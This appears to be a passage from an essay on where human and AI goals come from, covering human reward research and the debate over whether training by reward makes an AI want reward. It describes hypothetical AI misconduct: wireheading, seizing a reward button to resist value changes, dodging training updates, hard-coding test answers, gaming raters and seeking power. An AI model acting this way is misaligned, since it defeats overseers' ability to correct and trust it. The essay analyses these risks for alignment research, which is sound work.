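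Sutton applied similar ideas to people in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He said that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that predicting the next word isn't a real goal because it isn't aimed at changing the world. He suggested that reward for an animal means gaining pleasure and avoiding pain, and that a growing understanding of the environment should probably count too. That addition makes the theory more plausible as an account of scientists. It resembles the novelty reward that helped Singh and colleagues' simulated agents find worms but, like other proposed rewards, it needs independent evidence.

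Patel argued that children learn a great deal by imitation. Sutton disagreed, saying that infants wave their arms, move their eyes and try out sounds without anyone showing them which muscles to move. A child may want to make the same sound as an adult, but has to learn how by trial and error. Patel answered that people could not learn to hunt seals in the Arctic without copying others, since no individual could work out all the steps alone. Sutton accepted that people copy others, but considered this a small addition to the trial-and-error learning they share with other animals. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

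Sutton is probably right about muscles, but children copy more than his account would suggest. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a prize out of a box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent, so anyone could see that these steps did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to leave them out, but the children usually copied them. In 2021 Silver and colleagues speculated that reward could drive imitation, and children may well find it rewarding to do as adults do. But the prize alone can't explain why they copied the useless steps.

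## Where new human goals get their value, 2019 to 2026

A child who copies useless steps on a puzzle box must still treat some results as successes and others as failures. In most laboratory tasks, an experimenter marks the successes by handing out juice, money or points. Nobody does this outside the laboratory, a problem Juechems and Summerfield call the "reward paradox". People sense the taste of an apple or the warmth of a hug, but their brains have to work out what each is worth.

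Evolution might have built in the conversion from sensation to reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for needs such as hunger and fatigue, but they doubt that it explains why a hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian or to someone nervous about an exam. A moral conviction is harder to treat as part of the agent's surroundings than hunger is.

### Value as distance to a goal

Juechems and Summerfield start from an old theory of bodily needs. The body has setpoints, or desired levels, for things like warmth and water, and an animal acts to get closer to them. They suggest that people also learn setpoints for such things as financial security, professional status and moral worth. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts by which a person falls short of each setpoint, the overall distance is

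δ = (|x₁|ᵏ + |x₂|ᵏ + …)^(1/k)

and the reward for a step is the distance before it minus the distance after it. When k is 1, the shortfalls simply add up. When k is larger, the biggest shortfalls count for more.

Their example is a high-school student choosing a career. To maximise reward by planning, she would have to compare an enormous number of possible futures. They think she is more likely to decide to become a lawyer first and then do whatever brings her closer to that.

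Suppose she is four evenings short of the studying she needs and three evenings short of the time she wants with friends (these numbers are invented). Let k be 2. The distance is √(16 + 9) = 5, and an evening of study cuts it to √(9 + 9) = 4.24, so the reward is 0.76. The table assumes she studies on the first two evenings.

| Evening | Short on study | Short on friends | Reward for studying | Reward for seeing friends |
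|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

By the third evening, studying is worth much less, although nothing about law has changed, so she should go out. A reward function that gave a fixed amount for each evening of study would not reflect this drop in value.

But she could also reduce the distance by giving up on law. An agent that maximised this kind of reward and could choose its own setpoints would adopt only goals it had already reached. People sometimes lower their aims after a failure, but they also sign up for marathons and doctorates, so something other than closeness must guide which goals they adopt.

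Randall O'Reilly and colleagues had suggested part of an answer in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014). They thought people weigh costs and benefits carefully when choosing a goal, but mostly value progress towards it once they have committed. This might explain why the student doesn't reconsider law every time an evening's reading is dull. But to weigh costs and benefits before she has the goal, she needs some standard of value, and the theory of distance doesn't provide one.

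The direct evidence for the theory is modest. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. They tended to choose the scarcer animal. Activity in one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, and activity in a neighbouring part tracked the size of the imbalance. But the payment rule made balance profitable, so people may have valued it only for the money. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that this limits the conclusion.

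They also cite a 1997 study in which New York taxi drivers seemed to go home once they had earned a target amount, even on busy days. That finding has not held up well. In 2015, Henry Farber examined records of the city's taxi trips and found that drivers generally worked more when earnings were higher.

### Abstract images as rewards

If reaching a goal is rewarding in itself, people should be able to learn from a success that has never come with food, money or praise. *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) tested this by having people learn by trial and error which symbols to choose. In one condition, a good choice usually earned points. In the other, participants saw two new abstract images before each choice and were told which one was the goal. A good choice usually made the goal image appear. Because the images were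 new each time, none could build up a history of reward.

People learned from the images, though less well than from points. Brain scans showed reward-like signals in dopamine circuits when the goal image appeared. *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, an early version of the paper, reported that performance on a separate test of executive function (the ability to hold information in mind and control attention) correlated with learning from goals but not with learning from points. The published version says more cautiously that prefrontal control "may play a role" in shaping the signals.

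Other experiments separated goals from reward by changing the instructions. In earlier studies, people had always picked the best of several options, so the most rewarding option was also the one that fitted the task. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, sometimes asked people to pick the best option and sometimes the worst. When people had to pick the worst, their choices and brain activity depended mostly on how well an option fitted the task rather than how rewarding it was, though Frömer and colleagues also found separate signals of expected reward.

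Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021, *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*) found that prefrontal regions usually associated with value represented identical items differently depending on how useful they were for the current goal. They also found a pattern in the prefrontal cortex that represented value the same way whatever the goal. The brain may therefore revalue objects for each goal and still put the results on a common scale, which is roughly what someone who believes in a single reward signal would expect.

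### Why some goals are easier to learn from

In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) asked why people learn less well from goals than from points. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. On some blocks of trials the right key earned a point, and on others it produced that trial's goal image.

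In one experiment with 54 participants, each block used one to four pairs of goal and non-goal images. Participants had to remember only one pair on any trial, but they learned less well as the number of pairs in the block rose. Even with a single pair, they did worse than with points.

In another experiment, 51 participants saw eight geometric figures in each block, four of them goals. In the easy blocks, one feature, such as being filled in, identified every goal. In the hard blocks, participants had to combine shape, colour and fill, so the goals might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. Each goal appeared equally often in both kinds of block, but people learned the keys better in the easy ones.

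Molinaro and Collins conclude that people first hold a new goal in working memory, which leaves less capacity for learning how to reach it. If the goals have something in common, people compress them into a simple rule, which can then pass into long-term memory and work automatically. People also learned better in conditions where they responded faster to a goal image. Molinaro and Collins note that this is only a correlation, since people who had learned the right keys might respond faster because they expected to succeed.

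In a further experiment, the goal images stayed the same throughout. Participants eventually learned about as efficiently from goals as from points. They were indifferent to the goal images at first but came to prefer them to the others, apparently because they had been instructed to treat them as goals.

These experiments are good evidence that an outcome can guide human learning without first being paired with food or money, but much weaker evidence that people create ultimate aims. The experimenters chose every goal, and Rigoli (2026) points out in *On the origin of the reward function* that participants in instructed tasks generally may want to succeed only to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter. Although the images were new, the participants had spent years learning that they benefit from doing what teachers or instructions define as correct.

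### Goals that children and adults invent

Play comes closer to self-chosen goals. In 2023 Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz reported that four- and five-year-olds put in unnecessary effort when they fetched or searched for things in a game, but acted efficiently when they just needed the object. The children seemed to be making the task harder on purpose.

Chu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Schulz proposed in 2024 that such goals help people think, even when the goals are foolish or unachievable. A goal contains information that narrows the search for ideas. For example, a child who decides to cross the living room without touching the floor has to work out which furniture will bear her weight and how far she can jump. She may remember what she learned long after she loses interest in the game, and other people can use a plan without sharing the goal that led to it.

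If this is right, selection could have favoured a general tendency to invent goals and enjoy reaching them, without specifying any of the goals. That tendency would be as innate as a taste for sugar. Chu and colleagues' argument fits the idea of an evolved reward fairly well, provided the reward can attach to almost anything.

To study what invented goals consist of, Guy Davidson and colleagues put people in a simulated room with objects such as balls, blocks and a bin, and asked them to make up a single-player game and a way to score it. They collected nearly a hundred games and, in a paper published in 2025, translated each into a short program that computes a score from a record of what the player did. A program might give a point for every ball that lands in the bin, but only if the player has first built a tower beside it. Like a reward machine, such a program can express goals that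 depend on the order of events.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that recombined and altered pieces of these programs to produce new games. When its games were of the same general kinds as people's, human raters could not tell them apart. A mind could therefore represent an unlimited number of goals with a fairly small set of parts. But the model needed a standard for choosing which programs to keep, and it learned this from the games people had made. People must get their own standard from somewhere else. Representing a goal is also different from wanting it, since someone can understand the rules of a game perfectly and not want to play.

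### De Font-Reaulx's dilemma

Juechems and Summerfield concede they don't know where goals come from. If people choose goals for the reward they will bring, and reward is just progress towards goals, the explanation is circular. They suggest that some goals begin as means to basic needs and that others come from friends or advertising, and they suspect the process is partly arbitrary. Deutsch's view that objectives are ideas has a similar problem.

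In May 2026, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx framed this problem as a dilemma. Reward is supposed to update people's values, so it should be simple enough for innate circuits to produce. It is also supposed to be what people are ultimately trying to get. He doubts that the same thing can fill both roles.

Nativists say that all reward is primary reward, which consists of innate signals. These signals are well suited to updating values. But if people are also trying to get the signals themselves, then a mathematician's love of number theory and a parent's love for a child are only means of producing them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signals directly.

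On the goal-based view, reward is the achievement of whatever a person wants for its own sake, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Science and love are then ends in themselves. But people are not born wanting to prove the Goldbach conjecture, so they must acquire the goal. If they acquire it by learning, they need a prior target to measure their learning against, and an ultimate goal was supposed to be that target. If the prior target was also learned, it needs its own prior target, and so on without end. The goal also provides little feedback to learn from, because a mathematician might work on the conjecture for forty years without being rewarded.

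De Font-Reaulx's objection to nativism is strongest against the signal claim. A nativist who defends the event claim can say that a parent wants the child to be well, and that innate circuits make the child's recovery a rewarding event. The nativist can also propose a longer list of innate motives. Rigoli thinks the evidence supports including social and cognitive ones, because very young children in every culture studied seek to bond and collaborate with adults, and young children are often curious without getting any other benefit. If discovery is itself rewarding, a scientist doesn't study physics as a means to food.

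### How a means can become an end

The regress arises only if people must be aiming at something when they acquire a new ultimate goal. Rigoli describes a process that doesn't require this. Psychologists have long known that rats will press a lever to see a light that used to come before food. The obvious explanation is that the rats still hope for food and want the light only as a means to it.

John Parkinson and colleagues tested this explanation in 2005. They taught rats that a cue predicted sugar water, then made the rats ill after they drank it, so that they no longer wanted it. When the researchers introduced a lever that produced only the cue, the rats still pressed it. The lever was new to them, so they were not repeating an old habit, and they were apparently not hoping for sugar. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself.

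Robert Rescorla's work suggests that values can become more independent of the original reward at each step. He taught rats that a light predicted food and then, without giving any food, that a tone predicted the light. When he later made the food unattractive, the rats stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. He tested learned reactions rather than what the rats would work for, so the results support Rigoli's account only indirectly.

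Gordon Allport had made a similar suggestion about people in 1937. He wrote that a former sailor may long for the sea, although he first went there to earn a living. The sailor no longer wants the sea for the ordinary rewards that first drew him to it. This account includes the shaping claim but not the signal claim. It stops the regress because innate rewards can start the process without being what the person later aims at.

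It is less clear that the process can produce a goal like proving a theorem, because the new ends in the experiments are lights and tones. Rigoli speculates that people generalise. For example, someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents might infer that respecting tradition is what matters, and then pursue it in new situations. He says that nobody has tested this. He also thinks people can adopt other people's ends, which would help explain why so many lawyers' children become lawyers.

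Persistence is another problem. Rats gradually stop working for a cue once food no longer follows it, whereas some people pursue an unrewarded cause for life. Rigoli notes that people mostly acquire their ethical values when young and keep them, but they may keep them because other people go on rewarding them for it.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx escapes his dilemma by giving the two jobs to different things: innate reward signals update values, and basic value is the target.

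In his formal model a hidden parameter, θ, fixes the basic value u of each step, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of u instead of reward. It never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation, o, and revises the probability it gives to each possible θ by Bayes' rule:

new probability of θ ∝ probability of o if θ is true × old probability of θ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The agent then values each option by averaging over the possibilities.

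Suppose the law student thinks it equally likely that legal work has high basic value for her and that it has none. In this invented example, a day in a law office leaves her satisfied 80% of the time if the work has high value and 30% of the time if it has none. After one satisfying day, the probability that the work has high value is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 73%. After a second, it is 88%.

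If she knows that she has taken a drug that makes any day satisfying, a satisfying day is equally likely under both hypotheses. It is therefore not evidence for either, and the probability stays at 50%. This formalises de Font-Reaulx's answer to wireheading, which is that a rational agent of this kind has no reason to produce a signal that gives it no information.

The model also explains how aims can seem to change without a regress. The student's ultimate target stays the same, and only her estimate of what has basic value changes. De Font-Reaulx accepts the odd consequence that nothing is valuable simply as an end or simply as a means, because every motive tracks the same quantity.

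A GreaterWrong commenter, paul_dfr, draws the same distinction and adds that an agent unsure whether its signals are accurate should hesitate before doing anything irreversible. That would give the student a reason not to cut off her friends for the sake of law.

People probably don't apply Bayes' rule to everything they feel. De Font-Reaulx shows that simple temporal-difference learning can also work if the observation replaces reward. Under the usual technical assumptions, the learner's estimates converge on the true values if the signal for each step equals, on average, that step's basic value. But a learner this simple can't discount a signal that a drug produced, so only an agent that also reflects is protected against wireheading.

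Convergence fails if the signal is systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent for whom basic value depends on healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. If a slice of cake has a basic value of −0.5 but always produces a signal of 1, each slice moves the agent's estimate closer to 1 and further from −0.5.

This case is a problem for the theory because sugar is misleading only if something makes it true that healthy eating, and not sweetness, has basic value for this agent. De Font-Reaulx says his account of motivation doesn't require such a fact. He imagines Kurt, who tries to be as holy as possible, and points out that we can explain Kurt's behaviour even if holiness doesn't exist. That seems right, but if nothing makes one value of θ the true one, Kurt's estimates have nothing to converge on, and an electrode gives him no worse evidence than a prayer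 does. If innate circuits determine which value of θ is true, the theory moves back towards nativism.

### The reductionist reply

Ainslie thinks the same kind of reward governs both outward choices and purely mental processes such as attention and imagination. But he doesn't think evolution fixed in advance what would be rewarding. He therefore rejects the choice between a fixed list of innate rewards and goals that are independent of reward. People have built their lives around collections, faiths, theories and delusions, and he takes this variety as a sign that the sources of reward are open to arbitrary choice.

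On his account, people can produce much of this reward at will, but they don't do so all day because the reward depends on an appetite, and taking the reward too freely spoils that appetite. A solitaire player could declare a win at any time, but she remembers that cheating has always made the game worthless, so she ties her reward to the fall of the cards, which she doesn't control. A goal such as proving a theorem would work the same way, and success would be rare enough to stay exciting.

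If mental rewards are real, they should behave like other rewards. Gene Heyman and a colleague reported in 2021 that when people had opportunities to add small numbers, with no feedback about their answers, their attention followed Herrnstein's matching law. Explanations based on inner reward usually lack this kind of independent support. The result shows that a mental activity can act as a reinforcer, but the task was simple and the result doesn't show that every thought depends on reward.

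The solitaire player's motive is also harder to classify than it seems. Ainslie would say she refuses to cheat because cheating ruins the reward. Someone who thinks she simply wants to win would say that a false win isn't what she wants. On either account, she will play honestly. The two accounts would lead to different predictions if a drug could keep her appetite from fading however often she cheated, since a player who cared only about the reward should then start cheating. Turner's test has the same form, and nobody has run it on goals like these.

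### Whether a good life is a rewarding one

The philosopher Patrick Butlin addressed a practical side of the dispute in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). Some researchers want AI systems to learn what people value and act on it. People value things in several ways, including through their choices, their considered desires and their innate reward functions, so designers would have to decide which of these a system should learn. Butlin proposes testing each measure by asking whether a life that scored very highly on it would be good for the person living it.

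Reward does better on this test than one might expect. Butlin uses "reward function" to mean an innate disposition to treat some things as valuable for learning, so it covers food and some kinds of social contact but not a particular friend or a favourite book. If social reward requires real relationships, a life full of reward would include enough to eat, good company and little physical suffering. It would also include knowledge and achievement if, as several researchers think, progress in learning is itself rewarding.

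Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. If reward is a signal inside the head, a life of brain stimulation could score very high. If reward is pleasure, a life in Nozick's experience machine would score well too. And there may be no single human reward function for a machine to learn if the brain's several learning systems use different ones, or if Juechems and Summerfield are right that standard reinforcement learning describes people badly.

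Stimulating the brain's reward system with an electrode wouldn't satisfy an acquired goal, because a student who wants to be a good lawyer doesn't get what she wants by feeling like one. Her goal can still go wrong in other ways. She may have taken it from her parents or an advertisement without ever finding out whether it suits her. Molinaro and Collins connect their compressed rules with what philosophers call value capture, in which a simple measure replaces the richer value it stood for. A student who began by wanting to understand the law might end up wanting high marks, and a machine that served her current goal would help her get them. Her boredom in the library would be a better sign of the problem than her stated goal.

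## The dispute over whether training by reward creates a desire for reward, 2022 to 2025

Many researchers expected machines that learn from reward to pursue the reward itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically means building a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal, and that such a system tends towards wireheading as it becomes more intelligent. He thought the method an unpromising way to give machines good values.

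Alex Turner, who publishes online as TurnTrout, believed much the same while writing a PhD on reinforcement learning theory. In *Reward is not the optimization target* he argued that he and many textbooks had been wrong. Reward changes an agent during training, but in his view the resulting agent probably won't care mainly about reward.

### Reward as a multiplier

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a family that includes PPO, an algorithm developers have often used to train chatbots. The policy is a neural network with adjustable numbers called weights, written w. In a situation s, the network gives each possible action a a probability, π(a|s). After each attempt at a task, the training program changes the weights:

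w ← w + α × R × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

R is the total reward for the attempt and α is the learning rate. The term ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the change in the weights that would most quickly make the action at step t more likely in that situation, and Σ sums these changes over all steps. R only multiplies this sum, so a large reward makes everything the agent just did much more likely, a reward of zero changes nothing, and a negative reward makes the same actions less likely.

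Suppose a robot either puts a piece of rubbish in the bin or leaves it on the floor. It has a single weight, w, and uses the bin with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 50% when w is 0. ∇ log π for using the bin is 1 minus that probability, so it starts at 0.5. If α is 1 and the robot gets a reward of 1 for using the bin, w rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A reward of 2 would raise w to 1 and the probability to 73%.

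The robot never compares its options by how much reward they would bring. The training program uses R to update the robot and then discards it, and a designer could delete the reward function after training without affecting what the robot does. So the formula neither implies that the robot wants reward nor rules it out. A large network might contain a process that predicts reward and acts to get it, and the update would strengthen that process whenever it succeeded.

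### Pizza, rubbish and the button

In Turner's pizza example, reward mostly strengthens thoughts about food and friends. He also considers a diner who thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding". Eating the pizza then strengthens the diner's habit of acting for reward, and enough meals like this could turn the diner into a reward optimiser. Turner therefore thinks the most direct way for an agent to come to care about reward is to act for reward already.

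Turner's main example of a machine is an AI that collects rubbish. A person presses a button to reward it each time it puts some in a bin. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds pleasant, with "cognition-updater", which describes what the button does. Later the AI learns how the button works and considers pressing it. It can foresee that pressing it would make it more likely to do so again, and that it would gradually stop collecting rubbish. If it cares about getting rubbish into bins, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason, just as someone who cares about dogs doesn't want to stop caring about them.

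Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, pointed out that the AI might take control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change the AI's values. That could be just as dangerous, but the motive would not be a desire for reward.

The argument also depends on the order in which the AI learns. If it hits the button by accident early in training, before it can foresee the effects, the update will make it hit the button more often. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach, as one would keep cocaine away from a baby, until the AI understands what the button does.

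To find out whether such an AI had become a reward optimiser, a researcher would have to separate reward from cleared rubbish, which always came together in training. The researcher could let the AI choose between pressing a working button while the rubbish stays on the floor and clearing the rubbish while the button is disconnected. A reward optimiser would reliably choose the button. The test is behavioural, so an AI could count as a reward optimiser without containing any explicit representation of reward. One choice would not be enough, because the AI might press the button to protect its values, as Pope suggested, or clear the rubbish because it hasn't understood the button. The test also doesn't cover every kind of bad behaviour. An AI that hard-codes the answers to a software test is gaming the specification, which Turner has since distinguished from pursuing reward for its own sake.

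### Whether training selects for a desire for reward

A natural reply is that training keeps whatever earns the most reward, so it should favour agents that want reward. Turner answers that it equally favours agents that want anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that want reward, the goal or red things all score the same. He offers evolution as a counterexample to the general rule that selecting for something produces agents that want it, since evolution selected for fitness but produced people who execute adaptations rather than pursue fitness.

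Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimate of the value of every state and passes the value of rewarding states back, step by step, to the states that lead to them. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the far side of the world. If the drug gives a reward of 1,000 ten steps from now and the discount factor γ is 0.9, it is worth about 349 today. A life that brings a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth only 10, so the learner sets off to get the drug. But the guarantee requires the learner to evaluate every state or, if it learns by trial and error, to keep trying every action. Real agents can't do this, because some actions would kill them.

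Turner's reply about red objects works best when an agent has one narrow task. If an agent has to solve mazes, write sonnets and collect rubbish, training strengthens the motives specific to each task only some of the time, whereas a habit of working out what earns reward could help with all of them. Turner acknowledged that broad training might strengthen such a habit, but added that it would also favour agents that want to do each of the rewarded activities. He is right, but modern AI systems train on a very wide range of tasks, so the possibility he acknowledged matters more than his essay suggests.

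### People as evidence

Turner thinks people show that reward can produce motives other than a desire for reward. Children grow attached to friends and pets years before they learn that their brains contain reward circuits, and most adults avoid drugs they know are intensely rewarding. Turner later said that human values have failed to match the human reward system billions of times.

Neither observation is strong evidence against the view that people pursue reward. A child doesn't need to know about reward circuits to notice that playing with a friend feels good. An adult who refuses heroin may expect addiction to take away more pleasure than the drug would provide. People who have tried such drugs provide slightly better evidence. James Anthony and colleagues estimated from a US survey in the early 1990s that about 23% of people who had used heroin, and 17% of those who had used cocaine,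 had become dependent at some point. Most had therefore felt the reward without becoming dependent.

The billions of people are also weaker evidence than the number suggests, because they share nearly all their genes and so are closer to billions of trials of one design than to billions of different designs. Evolution had a very long time to adjust that design, and ancestors who neglected food and children for a direct source of reward would have left few descendants. An engineer's reward function hasn't gone through similar selection. Even if people mostly resist wireheading, the cause may be particular features of human reward circuits rather than a general effect of learning from reward.

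Turner concedes that some people value reward for its own sake. He thinks many value it weakly and a few strongly, though not exclusively, and he calls this the best remaining evidence that an AI might value it too. He expects intelligent agents that learn from reward to care about it as a secondary motive, after they have come to care about other things. His position is therefore weaker than his title suggests, because he accepts that training can produce a desire for reward and denies only that it does so by default.

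### Objections about learning and planning

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, replied to the essay soon after it appeared. He doubted that people are pure reinforcement learners, because human brains seem to do much besides search for rewarding behaviour. He found it hard to see how learning from innate reward alone could explain people's fear of death or their hopes for their children. If he is right, people's indifference to reward is weak evidence that a machine trained mostly by reward would be indifferent too, because that indifference may come from some part of the brain the machine lacks.

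Steven Byrnes answered that a program can contain prediction, innate reflexes and much else and still be a reinforcement learner. He thought innate reward was an outsized influence on people's goals, though not the only one. But he would have softened Turner's claim to say that a reinforcement learner won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

Christiano's other objection was that doing a task and getting reward for it are rarely quite the same. For example, a rater might judge a cleaning robot through a camera that can't see behind the sofa. If each room takes ten minutes, including one behind the sofa, a robot that wants a high rating will skip that part and get through about 11% more rooms, so training should favour it over a robot that wants clean rooms. This seems right, but a robot that only wants the visible floor to be clean would do equally well without caring about ratings. Training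 would favour a desire for ratings in particular only if the raters' mistakes were so varied that no simpler motive would earn the same ratings.

Turner replied that a clever agent can influence what it learns. In his example, an agent has come to like raspberries, which bring a reward of 1 each, and could enter a maze to get a blueberry worth 100. It foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future, so it stays out of the maze and never receives the training update. One critic objected that an agent able to foresee its own retraining could also foresee the reward of 100, and would go for it. The example doesn't settle the matter, because Turner assumes the agent judges plans by the number of raspberries, while the critic assumes it judges them by predicted reward.

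People also plan, and Turner's argument applies less clearly to planners. In a note he added in 2023, he said the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour without using a model of the world to look ahead. He expected similar conclusions for many model-based agents, but thought it would matter how much of an agent's computation is spent searching through possible actions when it makes a choice. He accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly to maximise reward, would take control of its reward and kill anyone who might interfere, but he didn't think real training would produce anything like it.

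In 2024 Seth Herd, a researcher who has worked on dopamine and human decision-making, argued that people use models of the world for their important decisions, so the essay doesn't apply to them. He thinks people do optimise reward, but badly, because they imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average how good each would feel. Someone who refuses the experience machine may just be picturing their family's grief. Herd expects more capable planners, human or artificial, to pursue reward more accurately.

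Herd is right that people plan, but planning alone doesn't determine what they plan for. A mother can use a detailed model of the world to find the best hospital for her child. To show that she is optimising reward, Herd would need evidence that she ranks hospitals by how she expects to feel. His prediction about ability could be tested by checking whether people who plan better are more willing to give up their other aims for pleasure. Some very able planners give up comfort and safety for a cause, which counts somewhat against his prediction.

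Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued that even a simple training method can produce an inner planner that optimises reward. His example, which he credits to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, is a choice between two levers, only one of which pays well. If that is the left lever, a network that receives no information and is trained by policy gradient will learn to pull it. If the experimenter then ends the training and swaps the levers, the network will keep pulling the left one indefinitely.

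Now suppose the network has a memory, receives a record of its recent rewards, and trains on many swaps. After a swap it fails perhaps five times and then changes levers, even though its weights no longer change, because it has learned to infer from its rewards when a swap has happened. For example, suppose the good lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the bad one 30%, and the network's initial estimate of the probability of a swap is 2%. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The probability is about 38% after four failures and 59% after five, so it is worth changing levers after the fifth failure.

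This example shows that a training method that doesn't plan can produce an agent that does. Evolution doesn't plan either, as Gwern pointed out, yet it produced people who do. The example is less informative about Turner's test, because pulling the right lever has no purpose apart from the reward. It does suggest that an agent may come to track reward when it can observe its reward and needs that information to choose well.

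### Evolution and lifetime learning as analogies

Researchers also disagree about which natural process AI training most resembles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, compares it with evolution. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that selecting a system for one exact objective does not make it pursue that objective, because evolution selected people for genetic fitness and they do not pursue it. He and Nate Soares use the comparison again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that AI systems will acquire strange drives that happened to earn reward in training, and that powerful systems will pursue those drives with disastrous results.

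Turner also cites evolution, but only as a counterexample to a general rule, and a counterexample doesn't have to resemble AI training closely. He thinks a person's learning during life is far more informative than evolution about what an AI will value. The brain and an AI system both learn by many small local changes, partly from reward and partly by predicting what comes next. He accepts that brains differ from AI systems in many ways, but thinks evolution differs from AI systems even more in nearly all of those ways.

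Developers usually build a language model by first training it to predict text, a stage known as pretraining, and then giving it reward for good answers. The three processes compare roughly as follows:

| | Evolution | Learning within a life | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which set up the brain and its reward circuits | Connections in one brain | Weights in one network |
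| How often feedback arrives | About once a generation | Many times a minute | At every fragment of text, then often once per task |
| What the learner knows when reward begins | Nothing | A few innate reactions | Much of what people have written, including about reward |
| Whether learning continues in use | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

Pope argues that evolution acts on genes, which he compares to the code that sets up an AI's training, while a person's values are stored in connections that each brain has to learn afresh. Ice cream is a standard example of evolutionary mismatch, since it appeals to tastes that evolved before it existed. Pope replies that people today eat ice cream, get reward for it and so learn to want more. On his account, nobody trained a brain in one environment and then moved it to another. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He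 admits this isn't easy, since modern reward functions are often neural networks that their designers don't fully understand.

Pope is right that the history of ice cream doesn't show how one trained system will behave in a new situation. But it does show that a reward function designed for one environment may produce unwanted motives in learners that use it in another. Developers face this problem whenever they apply an old reward function to new tasks, so evolution is still a useful comparison for them, if not for the AI itself.

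The comparison with a lifetime works less well for feedback. Dopamine neurons respond within a fraction of a second, whereas a language model may take hundreds of steps and then receive a single score for all of them. The policy-gradient formula weights useful and useless steps by the same reward, R, and only averaging over many attempts separates them. Similarly, a harmful gene can spread for a while if it is inherited alongside helpful ones. Pretraining is much closer to a brain's constant prediction of what it will see and hear next.

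Learning during use also affects Turner's argument about the button. *Two notions of a goal* points out that a system with a training cut-off stops learning once it is in use and only chooses actions, while people keep learning as they act. A person who tries a drug risks coming to want it more, but an AI with fixed weights does not, so Turner's reason for leaving the button alone doesn't apply to it. Such an AI also gains nothing from pressing the button unless it already wants reward.

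### What a trained model already knows

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in late 2025, in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He was about to join Anthropic and said he was speaking only for himself. Carlsmith argues that natural selection could not point human motives directly at fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model, however, learns what people mean by "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" during pretraining, before developers reward it for being any of these. He thinks this makes such concepts more likely to shape its motives, but grants that a system can understand honesty and not care about it.

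He also thinks pessimists treat an AI's strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in such situations as evidence that it is easier than they feared. This complaint is fair, but it is less reassuring about future systems, because good behaviour in low-stakes situations may not carry over to ones where an AI could gain a great deal of power.

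Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may still have quite alien motives, but denies that this must lead to disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many drives will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith answers that such a drive gives the system some reason to seize power, but that an aversion to deceiving or disobeying people, or a fear of failing, could outweigh that reason. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that an AI will have many drives, since it might care only about something like reward. For safety, he would rather have a system that reliably refuses certain actions than one whose long-term goals are exactly right. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain systems more intelligent than people.

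His point about concepts also applies to reward. A model trained on what people write about honesty is also trained on what they write about graders, test scores and reinforcement learning. In 2022 Turner dismissed the idea that an agent would think about reward early in training, saying one might as well expect it to think about the colour of the walls. He has since acknowledged that pretraining makes such thoughts possible from the start, and that training on human ratings may well reinforce them.

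## Building human social motives out of innate reward, 2022 to 2026

Christiano found it hard to see how learning from innate reward could explain people's hopes for their children. Byrnes, who answered him, has been trying to work out how it could. His theory is the most detailed current attempt to derive human motives from evolved reward. It traces compassion, pride and many aims that people seem to choose for themselves to small innate circuits that respond to thoughts in the rest of the brain.

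### A brain in two parts

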